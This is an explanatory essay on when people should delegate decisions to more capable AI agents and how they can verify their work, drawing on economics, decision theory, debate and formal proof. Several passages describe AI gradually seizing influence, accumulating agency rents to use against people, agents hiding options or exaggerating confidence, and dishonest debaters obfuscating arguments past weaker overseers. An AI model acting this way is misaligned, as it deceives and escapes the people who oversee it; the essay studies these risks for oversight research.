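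Heavy workloads and urgent deadlines have similar effects. A superior with many subordinates has less time to study each proposal, as Schwartz would have found with four or five AI projects running at once. A superior with little time before a product becomes obsolete is also more likely to approve proposals without checking them. Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in this, because agents who expect to get their way work harder at finding good projects. It is unclear how far that applies to an AI system, for which effort may not be a burden, but it may still apply to the people who work alongside one. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) summarises a model in which a firm withholds decisions from an AI system that decides better than its workers, because the workers would otherwise stop developing their own judgement.

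In the model, it is sensible for the principal to approve what the agent recommends because the agent's favourite project may be less good for the principal but is never bad. Aghion and Tirole discuss a variant in which one project would cause a loss. An uninformed principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that the proposal is not the harmful one. This safeguard requires evidence that the principal can verify, and there may be none when the agent is much more capable than the principal.

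Recent work on AI describes the same shift in authority. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an AI system that chooses which options managers see and how to present the trade-offs can gain real authority while the managers still sign off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that human approval can become "ceremonial" unless the person approving can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise, that person may take the blame for results they could not control.

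### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

An uninformed principal can also keep the decision and ask the agent for advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this with delegating and found that the principal does better to delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

In a textbook version of the problem, a department head must set a budget between $0 and $100,000 and thinks every figure in that range is equally likely to be right. An engineer knows the right figure but always wants $10,000 more. If the engineer decides, the budget is always $10,000 too high. If the head decides alone, the best choice is $50,000, which typically misses the right figure by about $29,000 (root mean square).

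Asking for advice falls in between. The head can't trust an exact figure, because the engineer would inflate it. The engineer can credibly convey only whether the right figure is above or below $30,000, and the head then chooses $65,000 or $15,000. If the right figure were exactly $30,000, the engineer would want $40,000, which is equally far from both choices, so the engineer would have no reason to lie. The typical error is about $18,000. Delegating is best here, and remains best until the engineer's bias reaches about $29,000.

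Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. That exception matters for AI because people who want a human to approve an AI system's decisions often have an extreme conflict in mind.

Later work has found exceptions to the main result. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias, who filters it. For some degrees of conflict, the minister then does better by asking for advice than by delegating. Deimen and Szalay describe a case in which the choice makes no difference because the informed party gets its way whoever has formal authority.

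All of this assumes that the head knows how biased the engineer is. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) criticises both Dessein's model and Aghion and Tirole's for this assumption, because people rarely know how far an AI system's aims differ from their own. A head who can't tell whether the engineer wants $10,000 more or $60,000 more can't apply Dessein's rule and needs one that allows for this uncertainty.

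### Would smarter agents be ruinous?

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people might gradually lose control of AI. They would train AI systems to pursue easily measured goals, which would slowly diverge from what people want. Some systems would also come to seek influence, and human control would weaken until people could no longer affect their society's direction.

The economist Robin Hanson took this to mean that smarter agents would exploit their principals so badly that everyone would end up worse off. He objected that economists had studied delegation problems at length without finding that smarter agents cause more trouble. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are already as smart as possible, and the losses are modest. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and suspected that the child would do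 better with smarter ones.

Christiano replied that these models assume a principal as perfect as the agent. In his altered version of the example, the child is in trouble once the king next door gets smarter advisers too. Competition between the kingdoms then becomes too complex for the child to follow, so he has to give his advisers more and more influence to keep up. Hanson answered that some models do combine a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that they don't show huge extra losses. He wrote that anyone who believed otherwise should produce a concrete model.

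Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature in 2020 to see who was right. After what they called extensive searching, and conversations with several specialists in contract theory, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a company that exploits its customers' mistakes. A reader pointed out that Carlier and Davidson had not described their search method, so it was hard to repeat the search or see what it might have missed.

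They concluded that the literature doesn't conflict with Christiano's scenario, which needs only ordinary agency rents. An agency rent is whatever an agent gets from a job beyond the minimum needed to get it done. AI systems could collect modest rents from many jobs and later use the accumulated wealth and influence against people. Agency models measure the rents but not how an agent uses them, so if an employee saves up, buys a gun and shoots the employer, the murder does not count as an agency rent.

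Carlier and Davidson also considered a more sudden kind of disaster, in which an AI system does something its principal never thought of. They borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine invents a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Almost all agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they rule out such a case. Most also assume that somebody can enforce the contract, which might not be true of an AI system more powerful than the courts and the police. A small change to a model's set-up can also reverse its conclusion, so results about managers and salespeople may not carry over to AI.

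Hanson responded in the comments that the review misstated his position. He had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied, not that the literature proves large losses impossible. He added that critics could call the assumptions of any theory unrealistic. He also thought that principals in ordinary life must often be unaware of what their agents could do, and that if models that ignored this had missed a large share of real problems, economists would have had strong reason to build better ones. Carlier and Davidson doubted that better models would teach much, because a model that assumes an unforeseen catastrophic action leads directly to catastrophe. Hanson answered that the supply and demand model is also simple but still useful.

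Hanson is right that an unusual case needs an argument, but the modest losses in standard models are weak evidence about AI. As one of his readers noted, those models assume a rational principal who understands the situation and can always decline to delegate. Such a principal wouldn't delegate if they expected it to leave them worse off than not delegating, so the models exclude the outcome in dispute by assumption. Christiano's example of the neighbouring kingdom also suggests that declining may not be a real option for a principal whose rivals delegate.

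Two years after Hanson asked for a concrete model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published one that meets his request in one respect: a more effective agent can do the principal unlimited harm. This result depends on assuming that the principal never revises the goal and that the things the goal leaves out can get worse without limit. It therefore supports Carlier and Davidson's suspicion that the assumptions in such models largely determine the results.

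### Principals who don't know what is possible

Other models published since the review come closer to an agent with a wider range of action than its principal. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal who doesn't know all the available actions and an agent who does. The agent always prefers a higher action than the principal would, such as a more expensive product. The principal can permit only options they know of, but the agent can reveal more before the principal decides what to permit.

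The agent gains most by hiding the moderate options. Suppose a manager who knew every product on the market would let a buyer spend up to $60. The buyer mentions products at $50 and $70 but none in between. The manager wants to give the buyer some room to use their expertise and finds a $50 limit too tight, so the manager permits the $70 product. Auster and Pavoni also cite their own survey of about 1,400 Italian investors. Those who knew less about finance reported that advisers had offered them fewer products and that they considered those products more extreme. This fits the model, although it relies on the investors' own accounts.

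The principal in this model can improve the outcome with a clause that lets the agent propose new options once it knows the details of the task. Under certain conditions, both sides benefit. However, the clause gives the agent less reason to be open at the start.

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a principal who misjudges how costly the work is for the agent. If a homeowner hasn't realised that some builders have unusually high costs, those builders will say so, since they would otherwise get no work. But nobody tells the homeowner when some builders can do the job far more cheaply than the homeowner had realised was possible. A principal who underestimates an agent may therefore continue to do so.

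In many new economic models, the principal still knows more than the agent. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), which presents its topic as more relevant than ever because of AI, the principal knows how the world works and the agent may be mistaken.

Losses in Auster and Pavoni's model stay limited because the agent can do only what the principal has named. Auster and Pavoni note that a principal who instead lists what is forbidden remains exposed to unanticipated actions. If the machine in Russell's example had been restricted to methods its principal already knew, it could not have used its catalyst, but it also could not have restored the oceans with it.

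## When is it rational to let a more capable agent decide?

A principal who confines a more capable agent to familiar methods avoids surprises but gives up much of what the agent could do. Whether to lift the restriction depends on the expected gains and losses. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, by Daniel Herrmann, Ben Levinstein and three colleagues, analyzes this tradeoff using three features of the agent. Accuracy is how close the agent's beliefs are to the truth. Alignment is how closely its aims match the principal's. Reach is the range of actions and problems open to it, including those the principal could not attempt.

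A principal who is unsure about all three features should delegate if the expected payoff is at least as high as from deciding alone. Delegating can be rational even without perfect alignment. For example, people sensibly hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay.

The framework assumes that both parties weigh every outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best average result, which neither people nor AI systems reliably do. The paper's defence is that if delegation is hard to justify with such orderly agents, it must be harder with opaque ones. This argument supports the paper's warnings about delegation better than its encouragement of it, since an erratic agent might not deliver the gains that an orderly one would.

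### Trusting an agent with every decision

Suppose first that the agent shares the principal's values and differs only in its beliefs. How good must those beliefs be before the principal should hand over every decision that might arise? *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) compares handing over decisions in this way to giving someone power of attorney. An older philosophical theory held that deferring to an expert means adopting the expert's opinions exactly. That rule fails when experts are unsure whether they are the best judge, so the paper proposes a weaker condition called total trust.

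Let X be any quantity, such as the profit from a venture, and t any figure. E(X) is the agent's estimate of X, which the principal does not yet know, and E_π is the principal's own estimate. The principal totally trusts the agent if

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t.

A principal totally trusts an agent if learning that the agent's estimate was at least t would make the principal's own estimate at least t too. Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal is willing to delegate every decision to an agent if and only if the principal totally trusts that agent. Without total trust, the principal will expect to do better on some decisions by deciding alone.

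An example shows why the condition allows no exceptions. Suppose an adviser makes estimates in multiples of $10, and the principal would value a venture at only $80 after learning that the adviser values it at $100 or more. The choice is between the venture and a certain $99. The adviser will pick the venture whenever its estimate is $100 or more, and the principal then expects $80 instead of $99. Otherwise, the adviser takes the $99, which the principal could have had anyway. The principal should therefore keep this decision and take the $99.

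A principal can have total trust in an agent and still disagree with it. Suppose a principal thinks a bridge is equally likely to be sound or unsound. An engineer will be 90% confident that the bridge is sound if it is sound, and 80% confident that it is unsound if it is unsound. A principal who knows this and hears "90% sound" should become certain that the bridge is sound, which is more confident than the engineer is. But the principal should still let the engineer decide, because the engineer is closer to the truth than the principal in either case. On an even $1 bet about whether the bridge is sound, the principal alone can expect to break even, while the engineer would always pick the winning side.

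Differing values make the requirement stricter. Let k be a complete description of what the agent believes and wants, u the principal's values and v the agent's. Herrmann, Levinstein and their colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a principal should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if the following holds for any two acts a and b and every k that the principal considers possible:

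if E_π[u(a) | k] > E_π[u(b) | k], then E_k[v(a)] > E_k[v(b)].

The first half describes a principal who, after learning everything about the agent's beliefs and values, prefers a to b. The second half requires the agent to prefer a to b as well.

One of the conditions does most of the work. It lets anyone combine two acts into a conditional one, such as "do a if it rains, otherwise do b". If there is one possible version of the agent that would choose wrongly between a and b, this makes it possible to construct a decision whose two options are identical unless the agent is that version. Delegating this decision can't help the principal and might hurt. (The other conditions are that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, that it may break ties either way, and that the principal prefers some guaranteed outcome to another.)

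The paper describes the requirement as near-perfect alignment. The requirement is so demanding because it covers every decision anyone could construct, including those designed to expose a disagreement. This makes it a good argument against giving an agent unlimited authority, but a weak one against delegating a particular job. The argument also applies to principals who keep the formal right to decide but approve whatever the agent recommends, since the agent then has real authority over everything.

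### Delegating one kind of decision

Suppose the only decision is whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, at a price nobody knows yet. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent shares the principal's values but is badly underconfident. It will give rain a probability of 60% if rain is coming and 40% if it isn't.

If the ticket costs 50 cents, a principal deciding alone can expect to break even. The agent buys only when rain is coming, which earns 25 cents on average. If the ticket costs 90 cents, the agent declines even when rain is coming and misses a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. But the principal alone would have declined too, so the principal loses nothing by delegating. The agent can be expected to do at least as well as the principal at any price, although a principal who heard the agent's forecast would sometimes disagree with its choice.

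Such a principal would do even better to hear the forecast and then decide. *local trust*, a post explaining the work of Dorst and colleagues, describes a slightly overconfident forecaster. When she says 75%, her listener should believe 70%. If a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 72 cents, she would buy it, but her listener should not. This differs from Dessein's result, in which delegating usually beats asking for advice, because Dessein's expert has a reason to distort the advice and this forecaster doesn't. The listener also needs to know how overconfident the forecaster is, which her forecast doesn't reveal.

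Trust limited to one subject is easier to justify. Dorst and colleagues prove that totally trusting an agent about a single quantity, such as next week's rainfall, is equivalent to expecting its estimate to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure. This holds even if the agent is unreliable about everything else. They also show that anyone willing to delegate all decisions about a question must trust the agent on that question. That such trust is always enough to justify delegating was still a conjecture in 2021.

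*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* uses a numerical example to show how accuracy and alignment trade off. In the example, Alice can open a box or leave it shut. The box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it shut is worth 0. The average is 2, so Alice always opens it. Before deciding, Bob learns one of the two values the box does not hold, so he knows more than Alice. In the misaligned version, opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to Alice, with equal probability.

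| What Bob learns | Average of the two values left | Bob with Alice's values | Bob who values opening by 4 more | Bob who values opening by 3 less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It isn't 8 | −1 | Leaves it shut | Opens | Leaves it shut |
| It isn't 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves it shut |
| It isn't −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| Alice's expected payoff | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

If Bob shares Alice's values, she can expect 14/6 points, or about 2.33, from letting him decide, so his help is worth up to a third of a point to her. With the misaligned Bob she can expect 23/12, or about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. The paper reaches the same conclusion, although its score for Bob omits two of the gains in its table. The Bob who likes opening boxes opens every box regardless of what he knows, while the Bob who dislikes it uses his knowledge but is too cautious.

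Small differences in values would not matter here, because misalignment harms Alice only when it changes a decision. Bob could value opening the box almost 1 more than Alice does, or almost 1.5 less, and still make every choice in the table as she would want. However, a Bob who valued opening 0.9 more would also open a box containing a guaranteed loss of 0.5, so Alice could trust him with this box but not with every box.

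In a second example, a misaligned agent is worth hiring. The box now holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice would leave it shut because the average is −$12.50. Bob again rules out one wrong amount, but he measures money by its square root, so a loss of $400 counts as −20 and a gain of $225 as 15. This leads him to take risks that Alice wouldn't. If he rules out the $25, he opens the box even though the remaining amounts average −$25. But he also opens it whenever he has ruled out the $400 loss, and overall he earns Alice an average of about $22.92, compared with $29.17 if he shared her values and nothing if she decided alone. She should therefore hire him for any fee below $22.92. The paper recommends delegating even at a fee of $50, but at that price she would lose money on average.

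### What reach adds

In both examples, Bob faces the same box as Alice. In practice, a more capable agent also comes across problems its principal would never meet and can take actions its principal could not.

To isolate the effect of having more options, the paper gives Alice and Bob identical values and beliefs but different sets of boxes. Alice can reach three. One is worth 2 on average, one is worth 0, and one has a negative average, so she leaves it shut. If she is equally likely to face any of them, she can expect 0.67. Bob can reach the same three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5, which brings his average to 1.90. Alice should let him act for her at any fee up to 1.23 per box, even though he is no better at judging boxes than she is.

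Even a hostile agent could be useful if it had enough reach. Alice gains from delegating to a Bob who tries to do as little for her as possible if his worst option is better for her than her own best one. But more reach can also make things worse, as the paper notes. If Bob could also reach a sixth box worth −10 to Alice, a Bob who shared her values would leave it shut, and her average would fall only to 1.58. If he had some reason of his own to open it, her average would be −0.08, and she would do better with her own three boxes. The catalyst in Russell's story of the oceans is like this sixth box, since only a machine that could invent it could use up the oxygen with it. Greater reach therefore makes alignment matter more, and the principal may not even know that the sixth box exists.

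### When agents deal with each other

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, move from one principal and one agent to several principals whose agents deal with each other on their behalf. They measure alignment and capability separately. Alignment is how similar the agent's preferences are to the principal's, from 0 (opposite) to 1 (identical), after adjusting for scale, since the same preferences can be written with larger or smaller numbers. Capability is the share of what the agent could have achieved, by its own preferences, that it does achieve. An agent that could have got anything from 0 to 10 and gets 8 has a capability of 0.8, whether or not its principal wanted that outcome.

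They also measure how similar the agents' preferences are and how well the agents cooperate. They prove that any of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same, so we cannot infer how well aligned an agent is from its capability alone. The proof shows only that these combinations are possible, and leaves open whether training tends to produce particular ones.

Agents can produce bad results together even if each wants exactly what its principal wants and chooses perfectly. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car that has it to itself, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion reduces its value to 3 each, and if both take the beachfront road, they get 0. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3, although they would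 have averaged 4 by splitting up. Sourbut and colleagues show that in other games, principals can lose almost everything at stake through this kind of failure.

They also tested how easily someone could estimate these measures from examples, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. Judging capability requires knowing how well the agent could have done, which the examples may never show. However, their method for estimating alignment uses data on what each outcome is worth to both the agent and the principal, and the principal doesn't know what each outcome is worth to an AI system.

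An experiment with real goods suggests that principals also find capability hard to judge. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude models buy and sell belongings for 69 employees, who could not step in. In two of the market's four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a noticeable difference when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku, in a different version, sold it to the same buyer for $38.

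The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A few dollars are easy to overlook, and people may care more about what they bought than about the price. But these participants could inspect every deal and understood the goods.

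### How well principals judge their agents

A principal who follows the framework can still delegate to the wrong agent if their beliefs about it are wrong. In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers who overestimate an AI system's success rate delegate too much and produce worse work, while those who underestimate it miss out on gains.

People seem to follow the framework's basic advice. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants chose between two AI agents meant to act on their preferences, and 82% chose one they expected to do at least as well as the other. But when one agent was in fact better for a participant, only 56% chose it, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most participants chose sensibly given their beliefs, but those beliefs were often wrong. People also correct such beliefs slowly. In *Belief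 Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who saw evidence of an AI system's accuracy adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as probability theory prescribes.

A more capable model can be a worse choice if people misjudge what it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model solve hard problems will probably trust it with the easier ones and get wrong answers. To study such inferences, the researchers asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had done on a different question, and asked again. They used nearly 19,000 of these responses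 to predict which questions people would give to real models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose for them. Those models are now old, but OpenAI's research agents still had similarly uneven abilities in 2026.

Asking an agent how confident it is may not help a user decide whether to delegate, because an agent that benefits from being chosen has a reason to exaggerate. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who makes this decision after hearing the agent's report. In one set of 100 situations, the user's best response to a report of high confidence was to delegate in 82 situations, while the best response to a report of low confidence was never to delegate.

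Principals can also learn whether to delegate by trial and error. In simulations for *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a principal repeatedly chose whether to delegate, recorded the payoffs, and came to favour whichever choice had done better. This worked when the payoffs didn't vary much. In the first box example, they vary so much that Alice and a perfectly aligned Bob would each have to decide on roughly 1,800 boxes before his advantage stood out clearly from luck. That many trials might be practical for small purchases, but not for handing over AI safety research.

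The paper acknowledges that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. If every trial carries a 1% chance of an irreparable disaster, the chance of getting through 100 trials without one is about 37%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most guarantees for learning algorithms assume every mistake is recoverable. It proves that without this assumption, a learner in general must either keep asking a mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

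A learning agent can ask its mentor for help less and less often and still avoid disaster if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks only in unfamiliar situations, gradually becomes self-sufficient, and does nearly as well as its mentor. This is reassuring if the mentor knows which actions are safe, but a principal who delegates because the agent knows more than the principal does may have no such mentor to offer it.

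## How can someone check work they could not have done?

A principal with no mentor to appoint can sometimes check the agent's work directly. Verification means finding out whether delegated work is right without redoing it, and it can take far less effort than the work itself. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone who knows the rules can check the finished grid in a couple of minutes.

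The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a more surprising example in the 1970s. Suppose an agent multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and returns a matrix C. The schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of C's million entries, or a billion in all. The principal can check C with about 3 million multiplications. They toss a coin 1,000 times to get a column r of zeros and ones, multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. They compare the final column with C times r. If C is correct, the two columns always match.

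If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. The matrix of errors is D = AB − C, and the test misses the errors only if D times r is zero in every row. If a row of D has an error in, say, the seventh column, changing the seventh toss from 0 to 1 changes that row's total by the size of the error, whatever the other 999 tosses are. At most one of the two outcomes can therefore make the total zero. The chance that a wrong C passes 20 rounds with fresh tosses is at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. The 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the work of multiplying A by B.

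The test is easy to try by hand. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the agent returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the test misses the error. With r = (0, 1), one gives (22, 50) and the other gives (22, 51), so the test catches it.

The principal must toss the coins that determine r after receiving C, because an agent who knew r in advance could prepare a wrong C that passes. Passing the check also doesn't show that A and B were the right matrices to multiply.

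Until November 2026, nobody could rule out a method for multiplying matrices that takes almost as little work as checking the product with Freivalds' test. OpenAI then proved that for n by n matrices, the work in the best possible method grows roughly as n to the power 9/4, compared with n² for the check. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying therefore takes ten times as much work as checking when n is 10,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected such a result to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check.

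### Questioning a stronger party

Interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, extend the idea behind Freivalds' test from one task to a great many. A verifier with little computing power questions a prover who may have unlimited power and may be lying. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover can have more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one. The verifier does not have to rely on the prover's interests or on a good contract, as the principal does in the economists' models, so it can safely question even a hostile prover.

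A method that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990 shows how the questioning works. The agent has to add up a formula's values over every combination of zeros and ones for its variables. Take g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y. Its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the correct total is 9. Suppose the agent claims 10.

1. The principal asks for the sum over y, with x left open. The true answer is 7x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9, which would expose the lie. The agent therefore invents a formula whose values add up to 10, such as 8x + 1.
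2. The principal picks a random x, say 5. The invented formula gives 41 and the true one 36, so the agent now has to defend a false claim about x = 5.
3. The principal asks for the formula at x = 5, with y left open. The true answer, 16y + 10, would give the lie away again, so the agent invents 21y + 10.
4. The principal picks a random y, say 7. The agent's formula gives 157. The principal works out g(5, 7) directly, gets 122, and has caught the agent.

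A formula with 40 variables can have about a trillion values to add, but the principal still asks only 40 questions and evaluates the formula once. An agent that gives a false total will almost always have to keep giving false answers, because two different formulas of this simple kind can agree at only a few points. If no variable has a power above 3 and the principal picks at random from a trillion numbers, a false total goes undetected with a probability of at most 120 in a trillion, or about one in 8 billion.

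*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) shows how a principal can use random questions to check the work of a more powerful computer. Earlier methods covered harder problems but could require an agent with impossible amounts of computing power, whereas this one needs only realistic amounts. The computation has to be set out in layers, each of which combines results from the layer below. The agent states the output, and the principal asks random questions that turn this claim into one about the next layer down. They repeat this until the claim is about the input, which the principal already has. The principal's work grows roughly with the length of the input plus the number of layers, so the method helps most when a computation has many operations in each layer but few layers, the sort that many processors could share.

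This could deal with one kind of hidden action, because a provider that promised to run an expensive AI model could prove that it did not substitute a cheap one. But the proof would show only that the model produced the answer, not that the answer was true. For most questions people ask an AI system, such as whether a business plan is sound, nobody can specify a computation that would determine the correct answer.

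### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a similar arrangement for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can check how long a passport takes, even though they could not have compared every destination.

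The hope behind debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In chess, for example, proving that White can force a win from some position might require examining more lines of play than anyone could read, because White needs an answer to every reply. But if the debaters are perfect players, one can play White and the other Black, and the judge only has to watch a single game to see who wins.

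Debate works only if the honest side can find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that people who tried it often couldn't. A dishonest debater can split a claim into so many plausible steps that the honest one is sure something is wrong but can't say where. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who examines a step at random will almost certainly pick a sound one. Debate also assumes that the two systems are about equally able, that they don't collude, and that the judge can correctly decide the small point the argument finally comes down to.

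*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules to deal with such arguments. One system breaks the claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, rather than having to point to the false one. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof requires the argument to be stable, which means roughly that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold is not stable, because if each step is independently 99% likely instead of certain, the chance that they all hold is less than one in 20,000.

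The experimental evidence is strongest for judges who lack information rather than skill. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about a story they could not read, while two models that could read it argued for different answers and quoted from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. The judges could have answered the questions by reading the story, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge wouldn't understand the material.

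*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a weaker system could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. At that gap, the stronger player can expect to score about ten points out of eleven. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and about 10% of the time when the task was to catch flaws planted in code. Debate had the highest success rate of the four games studied, but it still failed too often for a principal to rely on it.

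### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, a checker can in principle go through an argument line by line, but this is slow. In *Large Language Models in Math*, the mathematician Aaron Pixton (2025) found language models most useful where he could easily verify the output, such as code for a diagram, which he could run and look at. Proofs were hard to verify because a model could make a mistake in even the easiest line. One model split a problem into odd and even values of n, then claimed in the even case that n/2 was odd, which is false when n is a multiple of 4. Models have become far better at proofs since Pixton wrote in August 2025, but reading an unfamiliar proof is still hard work.

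Two months later, Ernest Ryu, an expert in optimisation then at UCLA, did such work himself. According to Quanta Magazine, ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs that contained useful steps. He checked them, kept the correct parts and fed those back. After about 12 hours over three days, he proved a simplified version of a problem from 1983, and a few days later he settled the original problem. Ryu could follow every line of a proof he couldn't have found so quickly alone.

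A principal who can't follow a proof can have a computer check it. The best-known system for this in mathematics is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving programs correct. Whoever writes the proof, human or AI, puts the statement and every step in a formal language. A small program at Lean's core accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, regardless of the writer's skill or motives. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from Lean's standard axioms, unless the core program has a bug or the writer has added an axiom. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, so a reader can check for additions.

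People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. A statement that looks deep might hold only because of a Lean convention they didn't expect. For the whole numbers from zero up, for example, Lean defines both 3 − 5 and 1 ÷ 0 as 0, because it is convenient for every operation to have a value. A definition might also be so strict that nothing satisfies it, which would make any claim about all the objects it describes trivially true.

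Statements are much shorter than proofs, though. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is 17 million lines long. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that members of the community around Lean and its mathematical library compiled the proof independently and confirmed that it passed. To know what it proves, a reader needs only the final statement and the definitions behind it, which are a tiny fraction of those lines. It is safest for the principal to fix the statement before the agent starts, because an agent free to choose its own might pick something easier to prove, just as an agent who knew the coin tosses in advance could get a wrong matrix past Freivalds' test.

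### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

A proof can be correct without anyone knowing why the theorem is true. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the long-standing Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to find even slightly better approximate solutions than current methods give. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof and some of the others had Lean certificates, but that apparently almost none of the hundreds of results had yet been understood by any human.

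His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found OpenAI's paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". Many of its citations were irrelevant, and it used earlier results without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. She asked an OpenAI model what one part of the construction was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. She therefore depended on one AI system to explain another's work, although the certificate limited the damage a wrong explanation could do.

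The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns how much faster a quantum computer can be at answering yes-or-no questions about a random string of zeros and ones. The probability that the quantum computer answers yes depends on the bits in the string. The conjecture says that if this probability varies much from one string to another, some single bit must have a substantial effect on it, however long the string is. This implies that an ordinary computer can predict the answer by finding the most influential bit, reading it, and repeating until the probability hardly varies with the remaining bits. The conjecture therefore rules out an exponential quantum advantage on most random inputs, when speed is measured by how many times the computer has to look at the string.

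PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced on 6 November that the start-up's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had found a proof on the third day of a run and that Lean had accepted it. Four theorists then read the proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter exposition for experts. They were well prepared because they had proved a special case in August.

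In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admitted that he had not yet understood the proof, and he no longer counted himself as an expert on his own conjecture. He believed the proof because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it. He had reason to want both, since he had blogged in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. The certificate gives better evidence that the theorem is true, while the experts are better placed to say which ideas made the proof work and where else they might apply.

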